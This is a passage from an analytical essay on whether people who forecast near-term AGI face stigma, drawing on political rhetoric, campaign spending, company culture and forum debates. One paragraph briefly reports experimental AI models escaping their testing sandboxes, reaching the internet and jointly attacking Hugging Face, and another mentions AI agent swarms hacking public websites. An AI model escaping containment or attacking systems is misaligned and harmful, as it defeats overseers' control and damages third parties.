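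The size of the penalty is the hardest part to measure. Researchers could show several groups the same forecast and evidence, but describe its author to one group as a "doomer", to another as someone with shares in an AI company, and to a third simply as a computer scientist. They could then ask each group how likely the forecast is. Also asking whether people would repeat it to a colleague under their own name would come closer to measuring stigma, because people can find a forecast believable and still not want to be associated with it.

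## What the same labels do in politics and policy

If a columnist calls someone a doomer, that person may lose some readers. When a president or a White House adviser uses the word, the listeners include officials whose jobs and budgets depend on the speaker, which gives officials who expect AGI soon a much stronger reason to keep quiet about it.

Much of what looks like a penalty in politics, though, is opposition to a policy. Someone who expects AGI within five years may still oppose regulating it, perhaps because they want their own country to build it first, while someone who expects it in a century may want strict rules now to deal with fraud or biased software. To tell stigma from a policy dispute, it helps to ask whether the critic would also attack the same forecast from someone who wanted no new laws. If not, the forecaster is facing ordinary political opposition to those laws.

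### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the new US vice president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

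"Hand-wringing" is a milder way of calling people alarmist, but by the test above, Vance's speech was mainly part of a policy dispute. He named no forecaster, disputed no date, and spent most of the speech on regulation, energy and jobs. He also granted that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes that line with approval.

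Vance made a forecast of his own when he told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings." He also said that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He gave no evidence for his forecast, even though "never" rules out every future date. A researcher who had told the same audience that AI would replace most workers by 2030 would probably have had to explain why.

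### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the forecasts themselves. In August 2025, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models were performing about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialities. He called AGI overhyped but added that the situation could change. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post and agreed that GPT-5 did not support the more extreme scenarios. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further and wrote on Twitter that the idea of AGI arriving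 soon had been "disproven".

Sacks gave reasons and didn't rely only on the label "doomer." He was right that no company had pulled far ahead of the others, and more than a year later OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are both producing new mathematics. But close competition doesn't make AGI less likely to arrive soon. If one company has a 10% chance of building it in a given year, five companies with the same independent chance have a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Real companies share methods and chips, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure would be lower than 41%, but competition still raises the chance that one of them builds AGI.

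Krishnan's claim was much weaker. Most people with short timelines had not expected AGI by the summer of 2025, so its absence could hardly refute them. Suppose a forecaster had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving by August 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. When August passes without AGI, the 50% falls only to about 48%. A disappointing model is also evidence of slower progress, which is a good reason to lower the figure further but falls well short of disproof. Several forecasters did push their forecasts to later dates that year.

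Some of Sacks's evidence is also out of date. He wrote that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. In 2026 OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that stores code (*'I am the hoax buster'*, AFP via RTL Today, 2026).

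### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had described AI in an essay as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media reports that Clark wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

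Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. It usually works through fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The large company might therefore welcome the rule. In Paris, Vance had advised governments to ask whether a safety regulation would benefit the public or the "massive incumbent" requesting it.

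It is a sensible question to ask about any company that lobbies for rules, but the answer depends on the rules. A rule that covers only the developers of the most advanced models would put little direct burden on most start-ups and would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

A year later, critics got better evidence about Anthropic's motives when *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He wrote that the draft read as if the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

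This supports the suspicion that Anthropic acts in its own interest. But it fits poorly with Sacks's accusation that the company was frightening people into heavy regulation, because here Anthropic seemed to be asking for light regulation.

Trump contradicted the charge more directly in September 2026, when he asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the effect, the executives were asking for rules that would hurt their companies rather than protect them from competition.

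Sacks soon widened the accusation from one company to a movement. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires in effective altruism. Rich donors have paid for a lot of work on AI risk, and a reader may reasonably want to know who funded a report. But the phrase covers anyone who takes the money or agrees with those who do. A forecaster can't escape the label by improving the forecast, so it comes much closer to stigma than his August post did.

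### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Until September 2026, Trump had said less about forecasts than his advisers had. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction, and the following Saturday Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon echoed him. On Monday 14 September Trump responded in six posts on his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a hoax, wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam".

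RTL Today reports that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The same day he phoned a Los Angeles conference during a live interview with Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, and assured the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

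Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. Sacks, whom Fortune was already calling the former AI czar, had suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and competition from open-source AI.

These statements are the clearest case of officials and their allies penalising a claim without regard to the evidence, since evidence about AI progress cannot rebut a charge of treason. A Trump official who expected AGI by 2028 would have had good reason that week to leave the date out of a memo. Still, Trump aimed the worst insults at people who opposed AI and data centres, many of whom have no forecast of when AGI will arrive, and he named Amodei only after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down.

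A week later, on 21 September, Trump complained that the warnings came from the same people who had said everyone would be dead (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). Past errors are a fair reason to doubt a forecaster, but only once the forecast's deadline has passed, and most of the prominent estimates had not reached theirs. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, for example, covered the next ten years.

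Extinction forecasts are also a poor test of forecasters' skill, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Anyone who looks back will find only forecasts that failed and forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. The same forecasters' predictions about smaller events are a fairer test.

### Growth and the race with China

The administration's other main argument, that restraining AI would hold back innovation and weaken America's lead, does not depend on name-calling. Vance said in Paris that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Sacks warned in January 2026 that pessimism could lose America its lead (Fortune, 2026), and Trump argued in September that any slowdown would waste the country's advantage over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation".

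Someone who expects AGI soon could accept all of this, and the argument is stronger if they are right, because falling six months behind matters far more in a race that might end in two years than in one that might last forty. Officials who invoke the race while dismissing AGI must mean a more ordinary contest over chips, exports and military equipment. That position is respectable, but it doesn't justify the same urgency as a race to superintelligence.

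The argument also depends on China not slowing down. Trump claimed that President Xi had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. In an article the day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's national security, but he meant that foreign powers could use it against China, and he called AI the main battleground of global competition. His article gives little reason to expect restraint. Neither side's timeline settles whether a diplomatic agreement could change that.

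### Campaign money

The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which Anthropic backed, wanted stronger safeguards.

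The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June 2026.

Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were evidently not punishing that concern. The race therefore gave other legislators less reason to avoid writing AI laws for fear of an expensive attack. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis in The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

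Leading the Future's stated aim was also to prevent a kind of law. It would have had the same reason to oppose the RAISE Act's co-author even if he had expected AGI in 2090. Its spending is good evidence of how much some investors dislike regulation, but it does little to show that people are penalized for forecasting near-term AGI.

The spending was not very effective either. The most the network spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculates that AI and cryptocurrency groups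 together spent $250 million, and that most of the money that could have made a difference went to losing candidates. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Signs that the penalty has weakened

Within three weeks of the "hoax" posts, Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He had also ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Federal officials now have to use a stronger term than "human-level", the phrase Nils Nilsson expected colleagues to laugh at in 2005. But the order makes the term safe to use by removing its specific meaning, since an official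 who says "super intelligence" may now be referring to a program that sorts tax forms.

The president's label did not stop his own administration from acting on some of the concerns he ridiculed. The task force had to reconcile Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called fiercely divided. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It later gave the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

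Members of both parties in Congress also proposed AI legislation. In the week after Coxon's resignation, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to test AI systems. They wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists several other joint efforts, including a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch". The Republican senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of the proposals to advance soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

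By 4 December there were three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards |
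| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act gives the most evidence about legislators' timelines. It would let the government require human oversight of AI development, which in effect would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Legislators would be unlikely to draft such a power if they thought fully automated research was a century away or feared that colleagues would laugh at them for mentioning it. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, a year after the date by which *AI 2027* now forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist. The government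 could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Only one Republican has backed the draft, and none of the three proposals is law.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. This was a forecast of early arrival, though without a date. Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Brockman had helped to fund Leading the Future, so he evidently saw no conflict between fearing superintelligence and opposing strict state laws. His case shows why it is a mistake to infer a person's timeline from their politics.

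Opinion polls suggest that a politician who gives such warnings has little to fear from voters. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll figure shows when people expect AGI, and someone can worry about survival without wanting to hear a date. Public opinion also can't protect junior officials, whose careers depend on their superiors.

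### What a penalty would look like

The people described here who spoke most freely had little to lose by it. Burnham leads his government, Hawley and Schiff answer to voters, and Altman runs a company. A penalty would be easiest to find among people who are rarely in the news, such as a candidate a minister passes over for a science post or an expert a committee decides not to call. An adviser might also write "in the coming decades" while privately expecting AGI by 2030.

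Anthropic's response to Sacks's attack in 2025 suggests how pressure can change what people emphasise. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei rebutted the accusations and aligned himself with Vance's views. Any company might do this after an attack from the White House. Anthropic was stressing agreement rather than withdrawing a forecast, and the following September Amodei issued the warning that provoked Trump.

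An official may soften a forecast for reasons other than fear. An adviser may leave a startling number out of a memo because the minister might stop reading there and miss the rest. Advisers also have good reason to omit dates from draft laws. A rule that applies once a model reaches a certain capability works whether that happens in 2027 or 2047, and legislators don't have to argue about timelines to pass it.

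Earlier drafts would help to distinguish caution about the evidence from fear of stigma. If an adviser's first draft gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and the final one has only the phrase "advancing rapidly", the comments on the drafts may show who objected and whether the objection was about the evidence or the adviser's reputation. Confidential forecasts from advisers would be as useful as those from company executives.

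Witness lists allow a rougher test that doesn't require confidential papers. Suppose 30% of qualified AI experts have short timelines, and a committee calls 20 witnesses. If timelines played no part in the choice, about six witnesses should have short timelines, and the chance of getting one or none is less than 1%. A list with so few would be strong evidence that something was keeping these experts out. The cause might not be stigma, because many experts with short timelines work for AI companies, and a committee can have good reasons not to fill its hearings with people from the companies it wants to regulate.

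## Pressure toward short timelines in AI companies and safety communities

At a company trying to build AGI, or on a forum whose members have worried about it for twenty years, someone who expects AGI in forty years may feel out of place. A government adviser, by contrast, may leave a near date out of a memo for fear of looking foolish. Jessica Taylor argued that money pushes forecasts towards early dates, but people at these companies and on these forums could drift that way even if they never thought about money.

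Short timelines are common in AI companies and safety communities partly because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years. If half of those 20 apply to a company whose goal is AGI, and only one in ten of the other 80 do, the company gets ten applicants with short timelines and eight without. Most of its applicants then have short timelines, although nobody has changed their mind. Shane Legg added to this effect at DeepMind by watching how candidates reacted to talk of near-term AGI.

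Once people have joined, they earn respect partly by predicting advances. Colleagues listen to an employee who predicted last year's breakthrough when the next one is discussed, but they seldom credit someone who correctly predicted that nothing much would happen, because no event reminds them of the forecast. Employees who doubt the whole project may find the work pointless and leave, or may stop being invited to important meetings. Newcomers who have no time to study the question adopt the date predicted by someone they admire.

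This pressure can exist without anyone punishing people who doubt short timelines. It becomes stigma only if the group would dismiss a long timeline regardless of the evidence for it.

### Ten forecasts from two people

Deference means adopting another person's forecast instead of forming one's own. Suppose two people separately analyse when AGI will arrive, and one concludes 10 years and the other 30. Eight colleagues have no time for their own analysis and adopt the first answer. The group's average is then (9 × 10 + 30)/10, or 12 years, but the two independent forecasts average 20.

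The group's forecast will also look more reliable than it is. Suppose each analysis is typically off by ten years, and the two analysts' errors are unrelated. Because nearly all the weight is on one analysis, the group's average will typically be off by about nine years. Someone who polls the group and assumes its members worked independently will expect an error of only about three years, which is typical for an average of ten separate analyses.

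Deference shortens a group's timelines only if the people its members admire have short ones. It can just as easily make a forecast too long. If the eight colleagues had adopted the other answer, the group's average would have been 28 years.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that people in effective altruism were treating each other's timelines as independent evidence when everything they knew might come from the same ten people. He also worried that people who mostly talked to each other would settle on similar timelines for no good reason. He proposed that anyone who reported a timeline should say whose it was.

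In the comments on Clarke's post, one reader recalled hearing from over a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain level. When asked why they thought so, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The reader followed up with a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis. It came true about a year later. The dozen forecasts therefore amounted to one good forecast from the head of a leading lab. People who couldn't judge the matter themselves did well to copy him, but they were wrong to present the forecast as something that many people had worked out.

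People can defer to others without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears "AGI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may feel persuaded by the reasons but actually be trusting the speaker. The listener also doesn't know whether the speaker would have mentioned reasons against that view. A third commenter described "anti-deference", in which people who have no respect for Gary Marcus hear his doubts about deep learning and expect AGI even sooner. This is a mistake unless Marcus is wrong more often than chance. If his opinion is merely uninformative, it gives no reason to change a forecast in either direction.

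Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most on timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next.

This supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people had a lot of influence, but not the idea that they all pushed others towards early dates. Cotra's median had been 2050 in her 2020 report, and she had recently moved it to about 2040. Kokotajlo's was 2027. The forum users named Cotra much more often than Kokotajlo, so in 2022 deference may well have made their timelines longer, and possibly too long, judging by progress since then.

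The survey has weaknesses. Anyone could answer it, and people with their own analysis had more reason to, because having one is prestigious on these forums. Some respondents who named themselves had probably absorbed more from Cotra than they realised.

The named forecasters were not all independent of each other either. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had all worked with Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on AI risk. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that its researchers summed up the ideas they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra's report was part of the work on "AI soon". Its median of 2050 counts in favour of the funder's research, because a funder that had already decided on "AI soon" would hardly have welcomed that date. But Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, and other people have made similar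 moves, so agreement on a date between the funder and the company is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

### "Feel the AGI"

At OpenAI, belief in AGI was partly a way to build morale. In 2023 *The Atlantic* reported that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party. Fortune (2025) recounts another story about him from *Empire of AI*, for which the journalist Karen Hao interviewed some 90 current and former employees. In 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection.

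Sutskever said this to his own staff rather than to investors, which is good evidence that he meant it. Neither story describes an employee withholding a longer forecast, though a junior employee in that meeting could plausibly have decided not to mention one of forty years. Neither the chant nor the talk of a bunker included a date. Many companies have slogans that their staff privately find silly, and the chant may not have persuaded everyone at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in his resignation thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

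Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the remaining problems in AI were solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on intuition from about 15 years of seeing how people's predictions turned out. Soon afterwards, in an X post quoted by Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch, he wrote that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at a San Francisco AI house party, but quite optimistic compared with those of a growing number of sceptics.

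Taken literally, Karpathy's remark means that people at the parties expected AGI in one to two years. He was probably exaggerating, and he had not surveyed the guests. But even read loosely, the remark describes a social circle in which ten years sounded pessimistic. Ten years was also the low end of the range that Helen Toner attributed to well-known sceptics in 2025.

According to Roytburg (2025), the interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world". *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a forum post from that December, suggests that this was because Karpathy was somebody these readers listened to, though equally prominent researchers had said similar things before. This is plausible, and it would mean that they had not been listening to the other researchers.

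Karpathy does not seem to have suffered for his forecast. Schwarz praised it as a middle position between doom and scepticism, although his own forecast was closer to those heard at the house parties. Caixin's *超级科技网红卡帕希*, a June 2026 profile of Karpathy, reports that he had joined Anthropic, whose chief executive had given much earlier dates. A company that insisted on short timelines would have been unlikely to hire the best-known advocate of longer ones, though a famous engineer can disagree more freely than an ordinary applicant.

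By then Karpathy had also changed his mind about part of the question. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Karpathy writes a lot of code and could see for himself whether the agents worked, so he could have changed his mind without social pressure. He also did so before he joined Anthropic, so his new job can't have been the cause.

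### LeCun and the "LLM-pilled"

Yann LeCun gives a more hostile account of life inside a large AI company. He left Meta at the end of 2025, after twelve years there, and then gave an interview to the *Financial Times*. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he called Meta's new AI recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they were sure large language models would lead to superintelligence. LeCun considers them a dead end for that purpose, and he was sure many people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying so in public. He said staying had become "politically difficult".

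LeCun later explained how he thought this had happened across the industry. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on his appearance at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he says that the companies all poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk doing anything different. He thinks the result is a monoculture built on "a bit of a delusion". Olson's *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (2025) had interpreted his departure in much the same way.

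His explanation resembles Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which managers copy each other's investments to share the blame for any failure. This can happen at Meta without anyone there being frightened or foolish.

But LeCun and his former colleagues disagree about how to build human-level AI rather than when it will arrive. He told the *Financial Times* that he hoped to have early versions of his alternative, which learns from video as well as text, within a year and full-scale systems a few years later. Somebody could agree with him that language models are a dead end and still expect human-level AI by 2035. Pressure to believe that language models will lead to human-level AI is therefore not quite the same as pressure to have short timelines, although in Silicon Valley the two beliefs usually go together.

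He had other reasons to leave Meta. It had drawn his research laboratory into short-term projects and put a 28-year-old with no research background above him, and there was talk of restricting what the laboratory could publish. LeCun also has an alternative to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that his start-up hoped to raise €500 million before launching a product, and Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, put the sum at $1 billion by June. This gives him a financial motive to disparage language models, just as people who believe in them may have one to exaggerate.

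The fundraising also shows that an eminent dissenter can do very well. Meta employed LeCun as its chief AI scientist for seven years, and he criticised language models in public for much of that time. When the company lost patience, investors were ready to fund him. A 26-year-old engineer at Meta who shared his opinion would have had no such alternative, and no journalist would have asked why the engineer left. Testimony from famous dissenters therefore has the same flaw as testimony from the founders who remember the old taboo, because it underrepresents the people most likely to suffer for their views.

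### What insiders know

People at AI companies might have short timelines simply because they know more. They use new models before the public does, and they know which experiments worked. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported figures that outsiders had not seen. One was that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because a program that writes code quickly can also write more than anyone needs. Still, an outsider would probably have guessed a lower figure.

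Anthropic also said that AI capable of designing and building its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. A company that only wanted to make AGI sound close could have left out this caveat.

Early access to models should not by itself change forecasts much. If an employee sees each model six months before the public and otherwise reasons like an outsider, the employee's forecast should run about six months ahead of the outsider's until the model comes out. A gap of eight or nine years, like the one Karpathy described, needs another explanation. The employees might have seen evidence that progress was speeding up, which would shorten a forecast by much more than six months, or they might have been influencing each other.

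One way to test whether insiders have good reasons for their timelines is to give outsiders the same evidence. If the outsiders then move most of the way towards the insiders' dates, the reasons were probably good. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026, when METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. But its forecasters already had short timelines, so a sceptical group would have been a better test.

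In July, Wiblin reviewed seven pieces of evidence about timelines from that year and found the case for acceleration less decisive than it first looked. Models still did much worse at messy work, such as running a real shop or café, than at tasks with clear goals. He called the nature of that gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Employees who watch models write code all day are seeing what the models do best, so insiders' experience can mislead as well as inform them.

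Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. If so, employees may face pressure from colleagues to take near-term superintelligence seriously and from the outside world to play it down. Public statements from AI companies would then be a poor guide to what people say at work, and could err in either direction. However, Ali (2026) noted that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

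### Long timelines on the forums

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* is by a member of effective altruism with long timelines who felt ignored. "I feel crazy and I must not be the only one," the writer said, and predicted that nobody would listen until AI shares crashed. The writer had been writing about the importance of AGI since before 2015, and denied only that it was close.

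The post argues that evidence against near-term AGI gets little attention in the community, even when it comes from respected members. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, had calculated that one more large jump in ability through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) would take a million times as much total computing power. The author was surprised how few people discussed this. The post also criticizes forecasters for repeatedly moving their dates to later years without asking whether their whole approach was wrong. Metaculus's forecast for AGI, for example, moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025.

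Some of those who replied partly agreed. The first commenter agreed that members were overestimating how close AGI was and would lose some credibility for it, but thought that even a 10% chance of AGI within the decade justified what the movement spent on it. Others objected that the money might do more good elsewhere, for example in nuclear disarmament, and that some work on AI safety could do harm.

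In this exchange, people answered the argument and conceded part of it, so it is not an example of a taboo. But it does suggest why someone with long timelines could still feel unheard. If a 10% chance is enough to justify the work, it makes no practical difference whether the true figure is 15% or 60%. A critic could persuade people to lower their estimate from 60% to 15% without changing anyone's plans.

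A forum discussion from October 2025 was a little rougher on a member who had put the chance of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1%. Several people wrote long, patient replies, but one posted a joke in which AI hunts down the last human, who uses his dying breath to tell it that it doesn't really count as AGI. In 2005, Nils Nilsson had expected this kind of ridicule for people with the opposite opinion.

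The same member argued that language models were helping mathematicians only as a search tool, but agreed that reading the literature and coming up with new proofs would count as having a novel idea. An opponent was ready to bet that a model would do this within two years, and it happened in about one. The member had other reasons for doubt that new proofs don't resolve, such as how many examples a model needs to learn something new. But the people on the forum who disagreed with the member about mathematics were right, so their resistance was at least not pure conformity.

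Some of the harshest reactions in this community are about whether to slow AI development and have little to do with timelines. One long-standing member, who favours speeding it up, wrote that disagreement on this point provokes a strong backlash and that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value. This policy dispute is much like the ones in Washington, and someone with very short timelines could take either side.

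### Valentine's deadline

In June 2025 the LessWrong user Valentine proposed a date for the community to check itself. Valentine had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and left in 2018. He later concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if the situation in January 2028 still feels much as it did in mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It compares talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but never gets any higher. It describes the community's main strategy for about two decades as frightening people into giving money, doing research or frightening others. It also suggests that some members project old emotional pain onto the world, and that they make each other more afraid by agreeing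 how bad things are.

Valentine admitted that the last idea is speculative. It is also a claim about motives, and frightened people can still be right about the danger. His proposal to set a date in advance is more useful, because it would stop people from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that few of them expected anything terrible by 2028. Reaching 2028 without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence against their views. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and a sceptic gives it 2%. Someone who trusts both equally at first, and then sees no AGI before 2028, should still think there is a 45% chance that the first forecaster had the better estimate.

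Habryka's answer fairly describes the people he knew, but it also explains Valentine's impression. Another commenter noted that outsiders mostly see dates from 2027 to 2029, because surprising predictions spread best on social media. The dates outsiders see are therefore several years earlier than the typical community member's forecast. A newcomer who defers to the most visible forecasts will adopt a shorter timeline than one who asks around.

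Valentine asked people to reconsider if 2028 felt much like June 2025. That now looks unlikely, because the end of 2026 already feels very different.

### Credibility and despair

The title *AI 2027* caused an argument inside and outside the safety community. Yudkowsky wrote that when he saw it, he shook his head at how it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains. He said nothing at the time because he didn't expect to be heard. He added that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs.

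Kokotajlo was surprised, because his team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and he was fairly confident that they would have chosen a different title if Yudkowsky had objected. The team had polled people on possible names. For a while Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though even that option came with a web address containing "2027". Another commenter defended the title, arguing that no alternative would have got as much attention.

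Yudkowsky was among the people forum users deferred to in 2022, and he was objecting to the best-known short timeline in the field. This counts against the idea that the community simply respects whoever names the earliest date. Yudkowsky also wrote that his main answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew when AGI would come. A critic in the discussion replied that he had also attacked her 2050 forecast as too late, had bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on the world ending by 2030, and had rarely criticised very early forecasts. Readers who admire him could therefore have adopted a short timeline because of which forecasts he chose to criticise.

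Whether the title of *AI 2027* has damaged the group's credibility won't be clear for another year. The group's latest forecasts have moved back towards 2027, so the title may embarrass the group less than Yudkowsky expected.

In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) complains that the safety community silences people for being too gloomy. According to the essay, members can say that AI is hard to control, that timelines are short and that humanity might not survive, but not that it is already too late. The essay claims that researchers who privately believe it is too late have to stop just short of saying so, because nobody funds work on a hopeless problem.

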